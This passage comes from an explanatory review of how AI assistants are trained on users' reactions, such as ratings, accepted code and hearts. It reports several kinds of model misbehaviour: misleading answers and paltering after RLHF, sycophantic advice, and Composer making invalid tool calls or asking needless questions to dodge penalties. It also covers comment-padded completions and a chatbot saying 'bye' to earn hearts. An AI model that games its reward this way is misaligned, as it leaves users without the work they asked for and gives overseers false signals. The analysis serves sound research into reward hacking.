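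The remedy bases the rating on a simulated outcome rather than on the chatbot's account of it. If the chatbot falsely says a television has 8K resolution, the simulated customer buys it, finds that it lacks 8K and gives a low rating. Liang and colleagues argue that this helps even when the simulation is sometimes wrong, because the chatbot cannot influence the simulation's mistakes and so gains nothing by misleading the customer.

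That removes a reason to deceive, but the simulation still has to include the facts that matter. In the contract example, a simulator that left out the renewal clause would predict no trouble, and the incomplete summary would still get a good rating. Similarly, participants in the shopping study who bought nothing received no new information, so they would never have known if the chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase.

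*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured a related problem, misleading language, rather than judges' errors. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of responses the top rating. On a shopping benchmark, four kinds of misleading language also became much more common, including unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading someone with statements that are literally true). The increases were smaller on a political neutrality benchmark, about 4% to 10%.

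### When acceptance measures something else

Acceptance can diverge from the target even if nobody is deceived. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared programmers' acceptance of a model's help with how fast they worked. The 243 participants, most of them students, had 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as possible. Some worked alone, and the rest had one of seven models, which either suggested code as the programmer typed or answered questions in a chat window. Programmers without a model averaged 400 seconds per task.

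| Model family | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Chat answers copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds faster | 15% | 35% |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds faster | 5% | 27% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds slower | 9% | 29% |

The times combine programmers who had suggestions with those who had chat. CodeLlama-34b ranks last on acceptance, although its users worked almost as fast as those with GPT-3.5. The evidence that acceptance and speed rank the models differently is weak, because the differences in acceptance and copying between the two CodeLlama models could be chance. The 64-second saving could also be chance, although among chat users, those with the larger CodeLlama were clearly faster than those with the smaller one. The study gives good reason to doubt that acceptance tracks speed, but three model families are too few to measure the relationship.

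Programmers' comments suggest why they accepted so little from CodeLlama-34b. In 54% of the comments on its suggestions, they complained of a lack of context, compared with 32% for CodeLlama-7b and 28% for GPT-3.5. For example, it sometimes suggested code in the wrong programming language. Its chat answers also took about twice as long to appear. These faults irritated people but apparently did not slow them down much.

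Programmers were also 3 to 10 times more likely to accept a suggestion if they had asked for it. A company could therefore raise its acceptance rate by making fewer unrequested suggestions, without improving the code. Ranking the models by whether accepted code was still there up to a minute later came closer to the speed results, with GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b both ahead of CodeLlama-7b.

The older eBay study by Kreutzer and colleagues (2018) shows how little ratings can contribute to training. They measured translations with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation. The original model scored 28.4. Training directly on users' star ratings gave 28.2, and randomly shuffling the ratings made no difference. Fine-tuning on titles with five stars raised the score to about 34.4, but fine-tuning on the same number of randomly selected titles raised it to 34.2, so the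 model had mostly benefited from seeing product titles, whatever their ratings.

One method used a second model to predict the star ratings. The predicted ratings rose after training, but BLEU showed no real gain. Kreutzer and colleagues found that the predictor greatly overrated translations with serious faults. A developer who checked progress with the same predictor would have wrongly concluded that the translations had improved.

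Shoppers' searches contained more specific information. Someone who searched for "candado", Spanish for "padlock", might click on a product whose title used "cerradura", another word for a lock. The query then showed which word the shopper would have used. Training on these matches raised a score for agreement with queries from 46 to 68, compared with 63 for training on the same titles without the query signal. BLEU rose only from 34.4 to 34.5. The model therefore improved mainly in using shoppers' vocabulary, which matters for search but is only part of a good translation.

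Kreutzer and colleagues had to combine even this signal with ordinary translation training, because otherwise the model would have learned to produce titles containing only the words of the query.

### Flattering answers

For personal advice, there may be no answer to look up, but researchers can compare a model's verdict with other people's. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) took 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. Responses from eleven widely used models contradicted that judgment in 51% of cases on average.

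Two preregistered experiments then measured how people react to such answers. In the first, 804 participants read about a conflict in which the community blamed one person, then read an AI answer that either supported that person or agreed with the community. In the second, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either flattered them or did not.

| Effect of the flattering answer | Written conflict | Participant's own conflict |
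|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the answer | up 9% | up 9% |
| Belief that the person was in the right | up 62% | up 25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | down 28% | down 10% |

Participants also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. If the community's verdict is correct, people in the first experiment rated the worse answer higher. J could then be negative for that kind of question, and training on the ratings would encourage flattery. OpenAI's GPT-4o update made this danger widely known in 2025.

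The second experiment is more realistic but has no independent verdict on each participant's conflict, so some participants may have been right, and the flattering chatbot right to support them. Cheng and colleagues also asked for ratings immediately after the conversation, so the experiments do not show whether people would still prefer the flattering answer if it later led them to lose a friend.

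Shapira and colleagues suspected that raters prefer agreement more strongly when the question is their own. The results do not clearly support this, since rated quality rose by about the same amount in both experiments. But one experiment used a single written answer and the other a long conversation, so comparing them does not test the idea directly.

Ratings on questions about values may also be less stable than they look. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that people answered inconsistently, in systematic ways, in two RLHF datasets. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. In such cases, what a developer treats as the target depends partly on which raters are included.

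### Learning from users' next messages

A developer can learn from a follow-up message what the user wanted and whether they were satisfied. Liu and colleagues studied two public collections of conversations. LMSYS users had come to compare models, while WildChat users had free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 108 conversations. In later turns, most messages contained feedback, and it was rarely positive. Refusals made up less than 3% of the models' responses, so they explain few of the complaints.

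Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve training. They took requests where the user had complained about the answer and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers. For one version of the training data, they gave it only the original request. For the other, they also gave it the first answer and the complaint. They trained two small models on each version and tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 short, two-part questions, and on 500 longer, more complex requests from WildBench.

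| Trained model and source of requests | MT-Bench, without complaint | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, without complaint | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three of four cases on the short questions but hurt in all four on the long ones. On WildBench, Vicuna scored lower after training than the 26.0 it had scored before. Simply encouraging answers that users had liked and discouraging those they had disliked also gave mixed results.

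Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations but did not test either directly. The complaints may help with easy tasks but not hard ones. Alternatively, the model may learn from the complaints to guess what users have left unsaid, which is useful for a vague request but harmful for a detailed one that it should follow closely.

Another of their results fits the second explanation. A reward model compared answers to LMSYS requests written with and without the complaint. It preferred the answer that used the complaint 48% of the time when given the complaint, but 19% of the time when given only the original request. Some complaints, like the request for a vegan recipe, may express only one user's wishes, and training on the revised answers would then teach the model to add details that nobody has asked for. Li and colleagues separate "Fix" from "Spec" to prevent this.

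Errors in finding the complaints may also have contributed. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to identify feedback, and on their hand-labelled conversations it found only 36% of it. About 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. If such a message was a new request, rewriting the first answer to satisfy it would make that answer worse.

### What makes false acceptance more likely

None of these studies varied the judges' time, so they cannot show how much judges would benefit from having more. In Wen's study, judges on the reading task used their full three minutes. Judges on the programming task used about nine of their ten minutes on average, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs yet made more mistakes on them. Giving more time only to the people who supply the training data may not be enough. One of the rewards for the reading task came from assessments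 made without a time limit, and the false-accept rate still rose by 24 points.

The evidence on expertise is also indirect. All the judges in Wen's study had relevant experience, but the study did not compare experts with beginners. In its three comparisons, between 71% and 90% of judges made more errors after the model was trained, so the increase did not come from a few gullible judges. Expertise in the subject may matter less than knowing what the particular output should contain. The man with the brain implant could recognise his own sentence without special training, but an experienced Python programmer still had to work out whether an unfamiliar program was correct.

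The strongest evidence is that people change their ratings after seeing the consequences. In Liang's study, participants lowered their average rating of the same chatbot by more than a point after learning the outcome. This supports Kongsilp's proposal to learn from users' later actions, such as returns, if the developer can link those actions to the original output.

How hard an output is to check probably matters too, since the judges in Wen's study struggled most with programs they could not easily read. A model can make checking harder by writing tangled code, and a developer can make it easier by requiring page references or simple, separate functions. Researchers could measure the effect by planting the same known errors in easy-to-check and hard-to-check outputs and varying how long judges have to find them.

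## Coding assistants trained on accepted and kept suggestions

Programmers can judge what they accept better than most users because they can run the code. Their editor can also record whether they keep it. Cursor, GitHub and Tencent have described how they train their coding assistants on these reactions, and their results are self-reported.

### How Cursor Tab learns when to stay silent

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. The existing code often doesn't contain enough information to predict the next edit, and a wrong suggestion is distracting, so the model also has to decide whether to suggest anything.

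A coding assistant can use a separate filter to decide when to show a suggestion. Parth Thakkar examined GitHub Copilot's internals in 2022 and found that it scored each situation using 11 features, such as the programming language and the user's reaction to the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) instead describes training the model that writes the suggestions to learn when not to make one.

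In a simplified version of Cursor's method, the model receives a reward of 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, then

expected reward for showing a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, which is better than silence, while one with a 10% chance earns −0.15, which is worse. The model therefore gets the most reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A developer who wanted a 40% threshold could use rewards of 0.6 and −0.4. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated because it also depends on the size of the suggestion and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

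Cursor trains the model with a *policy gradient* method, a kind of reinforcement learning. The size and direction of each training step come from

gradient of average reward = average of (reward × gradient of the log-probability of the action)

The average on the right must be taken over actions chosen by the current model, so the method needs on-policy data. If an updated model starts suggesting whole functions where the old one suggested single lines, the old log will contain few reactions to whole functions. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users and collects their reactions before the next step, a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

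Cursor reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher acceptance rate than its predecessor.

### Raising acceptance by suggesting less

Cursor trained the model on acceptance, so the higher acceptance rate shows that the training worked as intended, but not that the code got better or that users accepted more of it. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 25%, or 250. The new model would make 790, and users would accept 32%, or about 253. Nearly all of the improvement in the rate could come from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

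GitHub published similar figures in November 2025 for Copilot's next edit suggestions, which also predict a programmer's next edit. The last column of this table multiplies the two changes, assuming that both are relative and that the models had the same number of chances to make a suggestion.

| Release (2025, self-reported) | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
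| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub next edit, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub next edit, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub next edit, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Only the April release clearly increased the number of accepted suggestions, which showing fewer suggestions cannot do on its own. The other releases may still have been better products. In the Cursor example, the number of rejected suggestions falls from 750 to 537, so the programmer is interrupted less often. GitHub's users also hid suggestions less often after each release. The counts don't account for length, so programmers may have accepted more code in fewer suggestions.

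Filtering suggestions can greatly increase the acceptance rate without changing the underlying model. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) trained a program to predict acceptance from the records of 535 Copilot users at Microsoft. They then calculated the effect of hiding the 52.9% of suggestions it rated least likely to be accepted. Users had accepted 22.5% of all suggestions, but only 8.7% of those the program would have hidden.

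The paper estimates that the acceptance rate with the filter would be 45.6% and says this is probably an overestimate. The rate calculated from its own figures is about 38%. Users accepted 225 of 1,000 suggestions. The filter would have hidden 529, including 46 that users accepted, leaving 179 acceptances among 471 suggestions. This would raise the acceptance rate by more than two-thirds but hide a fifth of the suggestions users accepted.

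Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how much time a suggestion costs and saves. Mozannar and colleagues derive a break-even point, below which an assistant should stay silent:

break-even chance of acceptance = (checking time + waiting time) / (writing time after a rejection − editing time after an acceptance)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a programmer takes 5 seconds to check a suggestion, doesn't have to wait for it, and needs 25 seconds to write the code by hand or 5 seconds to tidy up an accepted suggestion. The break-even acceptance rate is then 5/(25 − 5), or 25%, the same as in Cursor's simplified example. But if one accepted suggestion in 40 contains a bug that later takes five minutes to fix, average editing time rises by 7.5 seconds and the break-even rate rises to 40%. Cursor's simplified reward doesn't account for this extra time. An accepted suggestion receives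 0.75 even if it has a hidden bug, while a visibly wrong suggestion that the user rejects receives −0.25.

The programmer's situation also affects acceptance. Using data from their earlier study of 21 programmers, Mozannar and colleagues predicted acceptance with 61.9% accuracy from the code and the suggestion. Accuracy rose to 83.6% when they added what the programmer was doing at the time, such as thinking or reading documentation. A model trained on acceptance may therefore partly learn when programmers are receptive to suggestions, which is useful for timing but is not evidence that the code is correct.

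### From accepted code to kept code

*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) gave GitHub an early reason to take acceptance seriously. The researchers, all at GitHub, matched survey answers from 2,047 Copilot users with records of their use. They asked users whether Copilot made them more productive, less frustrated, faster and so on, then averaged the answers and checked which records best predicted that average.

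| Measure | Average across users | Correlation with perceived productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 26% | 0.24 |
| Accepted suggestions unchanged after 30 seconds | 64% | 0.06 |
| Accepted suggestions unchanged after 10 minutes | 46% | 0.00 |
| Accepted suggestions mostly unchanged after 10 minutes | 76% | 0.04 |

Acceptance was the best single predictor, although a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation between users. The researchers had expected kept code to predict better. In hindsight, they suggest that a rough draft can help more than a perfect but obvious line, so a later edit doesn't mean that the suggestion failed. Kept code predicted nearly as well when they measured it as a share of all suggestions shown instead of accepted ones. The share that users accepted and left mostly unchanged for ten minutes had a correlation of 0.22.

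This study compares how productive users of one model feel, so it cannot show that a new model with a higher acceptance rate would make the same people more productive. The RealHumanEval experiment did compare models, and their ranking by acceptance seemed to differ from their ranking by users' working speed. Acceptance also varies when the model stays the same. Among Copilot users in the United States, it was 23.5% at weekends and 21.2% during working hours, mainly because different people were coding.

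Ziegler and colleagues considered acceptance useful for comparing small changes to a model but warned against blindly optimising for it. For example, a company could split each suggestion in half and offer the halves in turn. This would probably turn one acceptance into two, with few extra rejections and no benefit to the programmer.

Mozannar and colleagues found signs that a reward model could favour short fragments of code without anyone intending it. They took 164 short Python problems with correct solutions, cut each solution off at every possible point, and used their predictor to find the version most likely to be accepted. When the predictor had only the problem description to go on, it did not clearly favour short or long versions. When the code already contained a line or more, the top-scoring version ended within the first fifth of the solution for over 60 problems. For at least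 40, it was a single token. The first line of a solution is more likely to be right than the whole, so a short suggestion is safer. But Copilot may have shown many short suggestions, and the predictor may have learned the preference from those.

According to GitHub's *The road to better completions* (2025), the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many characters programmers accept and keep. An accepted suggestion that the programmer soon deletes no longer counts as a success, and splitting a suggestion in half doesn't increase the total.

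GitHub reports that its newer model increased accepted and retained characters by 20%, raised the acceptance rate by 12%, and cut the delay before a suggestion appears by 35%. Some of the gains in acceptance and retention may come from the shorter delay, because programmers have no use for a suggestion that appears after they have typed the line.

An early version of GitHub's completion model trained with reinforcement learning wrote completions that were too long and full of comments, which GitHub calls reward hacking. Comments can easily lengthen a suggestion without risking an error in the program. GitHub responded by penalising unnecessary comments. It also runs the generated code against tests, has a language model score it and asks its own developers to try it, so it does not depend on users to find every fault.

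### Training on what the programmer leaves behind

In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained the model behind Tencent's CodeBuddy assistant on the code that programmers eventually left in place, whether or not they had accepted the assistant's suggestion.

When CodeBuddy makes a suggestion, Echo records the code before and after the cursor, then tracks the text between them as the programmer types, edits or accepts suggestions. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, Echo treats that text as the finished answer. A language model shortens it to the part needed at the time of the suggestion, and further checks remove broken code, passwords and unclear examples. The assistant then learns to imitate the remaining examples.

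Suppose CodeBuddy suggests code for calculating an average, and the programmer adds a check for an empty list. Echo would train the model to include the check next time, which is more informative than recording a rejection. But if the programmer doesn't think of empty lists either, Echo will treat the faulty code as correct and the model will learn to repeat the error, as in the theory of learning from edits.

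Dong and colleagues used 50,000 examples for their main training. They report results for programmers at Tencent Cloud over five months and for a separate group of outside users.

| Users (self-reported) | Acceptance rate | Share of code written by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent Cloud | 25.7% → 35.7% | 35.2% → 38.3% |
| Outside users | 25.01% → 37.55% | 36.05% → 40.58% |

The gains among outside users make it less likely that the model had merely learned the habits of Tencent's own programmers. The assistant's share of the code also rose, which helps rule out the possibility that it was only suggesting less code. But the acceptance rate at Tencent Cloud grew by 39% in relative terms, and the assistant's share of the code by only 9%. Fewer or shorter suggestions could explain part of that difference.

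The training mixture makes this explanation plausible, because it includes examples where the right answer is to suggest nothing. With 50,000 examples, the researchers found that one of these for every ten others worked best. When there were too many, the model tended to suggest nothing. GitHub had a similar problem when it first trained its next edit model on finished code changes, which contain few examples of work in progress. That model tended not to edit unfinished code and often did nothing.

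Dong and colleagues call acceptance and the assistant's share of the code "un-gamifiable" measures. GitHub's experience contradicts this, at least for acceptance. Neither measure counts defects, so the results cannot show whether the accepted code was more correct. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a programmer's final version may be a temporary "compromise", such as a quick workaround, and propose building a system to judge its quality.

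### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, a model that carries out requests by reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains it on users' reactions. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards. After updating the model, Cursor runs tests to catch serious regressions and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

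Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test and reports that the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. The first two changes are small, and the company gives no margins of error. Both also reflect users' reactions, which the training aims to improve.

The training produced two kinds of reward hacking. In the first, Composer learned to make invalid tool calls, such as a badly formed instruction to read a file, on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so they never led to a negative reward. If the agent has a 20% chance of success on a hard task, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, a real attempt earns −0.6 on average. An invalid call earns nothing, so it is the better choice. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls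 as negative examples, but does not explain in its account how it discovered the problem.

The second hack was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and the model learned to avoid the penalty for bad code by asking clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Such questions are often the right response to an ambiguous request, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, so the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

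Both hacks exploit a reward of zero for not trying, an option Cursor had deliberately built into Tab. The option works for Tab because the programmer hasn't asked for anything and can keep typing, but Composer's users have asked for a piece of work and are left without a result if the model avoids it.

### Whether real users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live training but also harder for a model to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get something done and will object if it doesn't work. The researchers add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition, and each attempted hack exposes a problem to fix.

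Training on real users avoids the limits of simulated ones, but the two hacks only partly support the argument. A user who received a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor was discarding the example, so the model was not penalized for it. In the second case, Cursor cites a falling edit rate as evidence, which it could see because it was tracking edits as well as reward.

Both hacks also left obvious traces, either a call that didn't work or an edit that never appeared. Code with a hidden bug leaves no such trace, so the user sees a finished task, keeps the edit and has no reason to complain, and all the signals improve. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, even judges who ran the programs accepted more of the wrong ones after the model was trained.

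The condition that the reward "truly captures what users want" therefore assumes that the main difficulty has already been solved. Composer typically gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but users want code that still works next month. Cursor's tests before each release may catch some of the faults that users miss.

Cursor expects agents to work on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours to judge a complete result. Users would give feedback less often, but the company expects it to be clearer. With a complete result, users can better judge whether the task is finished, but they also have more code to check.

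### What later changes reveal about accepted code

A longer wait would give hidden faults time to appear. In their earlier study of Copilot users, Mozannar and colleagues recommended measuring how much accepted code survives after a set time, because programmers often accept first and check later. Independent research on code from AI agents gives some idea of what can be learned from measuring survival. People had already accepted this code in one sense, by merging it into a project.

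In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed code in 182 open-source projects for just over a year. They traced each added line until a later change altered or removed it, and classified the reason for the change. Lines from agents and from people were changed at similar rates overall, but agents' lines had a 46% higher rate of corrective changes (bug fixes, security fixes and reversals). Agents' contributions also introduced more security weaknesses and more dependencies with known vulnerabilities.

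If these results hold, measuring only whether code survived would not have revealed the difference in quality. Programmers change good code to add features and leave bad code in place if nobody has found the fault, so a developer can learn more from why a line changed than from whether it changed.

Skipping review before a merge may also lead to more maintenance. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of changes that a project merged without review, the extra maintenance associated with agents' code was about 6% higher. A merge without review resembles an acceptance by a user who hasn't looked closely. The maintenance finding is a correlation between projects, though, and those that skip reviews may differ in other ways that lead to more repairs.

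*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) applied the methods of five earlier studies to 854,139 lines from 215 projects. Like Xia and Miller's study, it found no significant overall difference in survival within projects, but the result for corrective changes depended on the method used to classify them. Simple keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels (0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), while language models reached about 0.7. Xia and Miller had used rules first and a language model for unclear cases. Their check, on 100 changes that one of them labelled, gave much higher agreement, 0.94.

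Even the basic comparison of survival can change with the method. The researchers' earlier study, *Will It Survive?* (2026), found that agents' code lasted longer than human code when each merged contribution counted equally, but not when each line did, which gives large contributions more weight. For Devin, an agent that works with little supervision, 15 of 22 analyses across projects suggested that its code was changed sooner when every line counted as independent evidence. Only three did once Rahman and colleagues accounted for the way one change can rewrite many lines in a project. Code from agents that people supervise more closely, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code.

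None of these studies compares a model trained on acceptance with one trained another way, so they cannot show whether training on acceptance causes defects. But they suggest that a small increase in how long edits survive, like the one Cursor reports for Composer, is weak evidence of fewer bugs.

Waiting for better evidence also conflicts with the need for on-policy data. With a new version every five hours, Composer could go through 144 versions in 30 days, so a month of survival data would describe a model users no longer have. The ten-minute measure that Ziegler and colleagues tested would be available in time for the next update, but many bugs take longer to appear.

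## Chatbots and feeds trained on users' reactions

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice or scrolls through a feed of short videos usually can't test the output the way a programmer can test code. The developer may also have no clear idea of what makes an output good, except that users enjoy it. Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese video company Kuaishou have trained such products on users' reactions and reported what happened. As with coding assistants, most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

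### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to give it a heart, and they do this for about one message in 1,000. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned these hearts into a reward and tested the results on live users.

The researchers chose hearts partly because of a link with *retention*, meaning that a new user is still active in the second week. If the share of messages a user gave a heart on the first day was ten percentage points higher (say, one in ten instead of none), the odds of retention were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for how many prompts people sent and how often they generated images, but the link is still only an association. People who enjoy chatting with an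 AI companion may give more hearts and also come back more often, so a chatbot that earns more hearts won't necessarily keep more users.

A signal this rare also has a very small J. If half of all messages were good and only good ones got hearts, the true-accept rate would be 0.2% and J would be 0.002. Raising the share of good messages from 50% to 70% would then add just 400 hearts per million messages.

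Meta therefore trained a reward model, called P[Love], to predict hearts. The training data was a million responses, each with the conversation before it. The researchers raised the share with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough positive examples. They counted every response without a heart as a negative, although most users who left no heart had probably not bothered to react.

The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and P[Love]. In every version, helpfulness, learned from expert annotators' comparisons, had a weight of 0.7 and safety had 0.3. P[Love] had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one. For each training prompt, the model wrote four responses and learned from the one with the best score, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Meta then randomly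 assigned live users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on P[Love] | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Needless refusals | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million responses to 1,097 and 1,280. The relative increases have 95% confidence intervals of 0.7% to 18.7% for the smaller gain and 18.7% to 37.4% for the larger one. Both intervals are probably too narrow because the calculation treats prompts as independent, but one user may send many prompts, and some users give hearts much more readily than others. The smaller gain could be due to chance, but the larger one is hard to explain that way.

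### What the extra hearts cost

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Percentages describe these scores poorly, because the scores come from a reward model trained on comparisons and only the differences between them are meaningful. If the scores are still on the scale used in training, a gap of 0.25 means that the helpfulness model gives the baseline's response about a 56% chance of being preferred to the aggressive version's. Against the moderate version, the baseline's chance is about 52%.

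The researchers attribute the loss to a limited "optimization budget", since training used to earn hearts cannot be used to improve helpfulness. They had found hearts and helpfulness to be positively correlated in general, but under Laidlaw and colleagues' theory, a correlation at the start doesn't guarantee that optimising one will improve the other.

The clearest reward hack was saying goodbye. Users often end a conversation by giving a heart, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. When users typed gibberish, the aggressive version sometimes replied to every message with a goodbye. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

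Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, but more than half of the rise in "bye" was already present in the moderate one. In one of their sample comparisons between the baseline and the moderate version, the higher-scoring response to a user's greeting says it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day.

Farewells explain little of the gain in hearts, though. If adding "bye" doubled a message's chance of a heart, the extra farewells in the aggressive version would account for only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Most of the rest probably came from tone, since responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks while their length changed by no more than 2%. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. A warmer tone may be a real improvement for someone who wants company, so the extra hearts may not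 all come from reward hacking.

The researchers controlled the hacking by trying several weights and favouring a low one. A lower weight makes the model less likely to learn to say farewell, but also less likely to learn anything useful that it might get from hearts. It also does little to stop farewells in the wrong place. Each reward model scored responses to its own set of prompts, so a response that gained a high P[Love] score for a farewell did not lose helpfulness points for it. For future work, Han and colleagues suggest giving the heart reward only to responses with high helpfulness scores. They expect this to allow "bye" at the end of a conversation but not in the middle of one.

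### What a correlation of 0.95 shows

Before the live test, Han and colleagues tested P[Love] on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which Meta had trained on hearts. They calculated each version's average P[Love] score on the same 10,000 prompts and compared the scores with the changes in hearts in live tests. The correlation was 0.95. They conclude that Meta can use the score to predict whether a new model will please users more or less than the old one.

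The result shows that P[Love] predicts hearts well. It doesn't show whether hearts track quality, because both sides of the comparison measure the same reaction. In the trained versions, P[Love] scores rose by 18% and 33% and hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The prediction was right about the direction and roughly right about the size, but helpfulness fell.

P[Love] was also poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones. Han and colleagues read through responses that had received hearts and found that users rewarded factual answers only when they perceived them as correct. They concluded that the reward model was probably useful only for tone and style, and recommended separate checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety before release.

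P[Love] also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, since users rarely react positively to being refused. Filtering out unsafe examples barely helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to counter this bias.

The yes-or-no format was a smaller problem. In a side experiment, the researchers took a public dataset of paired responses, kept one response from each pair at random and labelled it good or bad according to the original comparison. A reward model trained on these single labels was only 3% less accurate at choosing between two responses than one trained on the full pairs. But the labels came from annotators who had compared two responses, which chatbot users normally don't do.

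### When a higher score meant less use

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions, V1 to V15, of the models that another team at Meta built for the AI characters people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated target is engagement, which it measures in week-long A/B tests as *breadth* (how regularly people use the characters) and *depth* (how much they use them, if they use them at all). These tests can show when a proxy reward diverges from the target, although they don't measure whether the conversations are good for anyone.

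The main reward came from a model trained on annotators' preferences between responses. Before each release, the researchers calculated a *win rate*, the share of prompts on which this kind of reward model scored the new version's response higher than the old one's. Successful versions usually had win rates of 50–65%. V12 reached 70.7% on prompts from users but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testing. In the live test, breadth hardly changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%, whereas the previous version had raised depth by 18.2%.

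Nie and colleagues conclude that V12 had overfitted the reward model: training had pushed it towards responses that scored well only because the reward model was unreliable on them. One sign was heavy use of emojis, and the researchers later changed the annotation guidelines and training data to reduce it.

The reward models' low accuracy makes this explanation credible. On live chats collected after their training data, the models agreed with annotators only 50–55% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Retraining on the new conversations raised agreement to about 63–67%. A reward model can therefore become outdated within a month or two, and a policy that keeps optimising against it may learn little except the reward model's mistakes.

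After V12, the researchers aimed for win rates of about 60% and treated anything above 65% as a warning, though the paper gives the limit as 70% in another place. The next three versions again increased engagement. A limit like this is easy to apply, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one failure.

### Four biases in thumbs and continued conversations

V12 failed because of a reward model trained on annotators' preferences, not because of training on thumbs. But Nie and colleagues had also trained models to predict several user reactions, including hearts, thumbs and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They found four biases that made these models unsuitable as direct rewards:

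- **Delayed feedback:** Users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question. They wait for the final answer, so the reward model learns to prefer long answers to questions. This is the opposite of the Composer problem, where the reward encouraged too many questions.
- **Endings:** Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common. The reward model learns to like both, much as P[Love] learned to like "bye".
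- **Different kinds of conversation:** The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies a lot between, for example, romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can predict reactions well just by recognising the kind of conversation.
- **Earlier messages:** The reward model pays too much attention to whether the user already seemed happy, and too little to the latest response.

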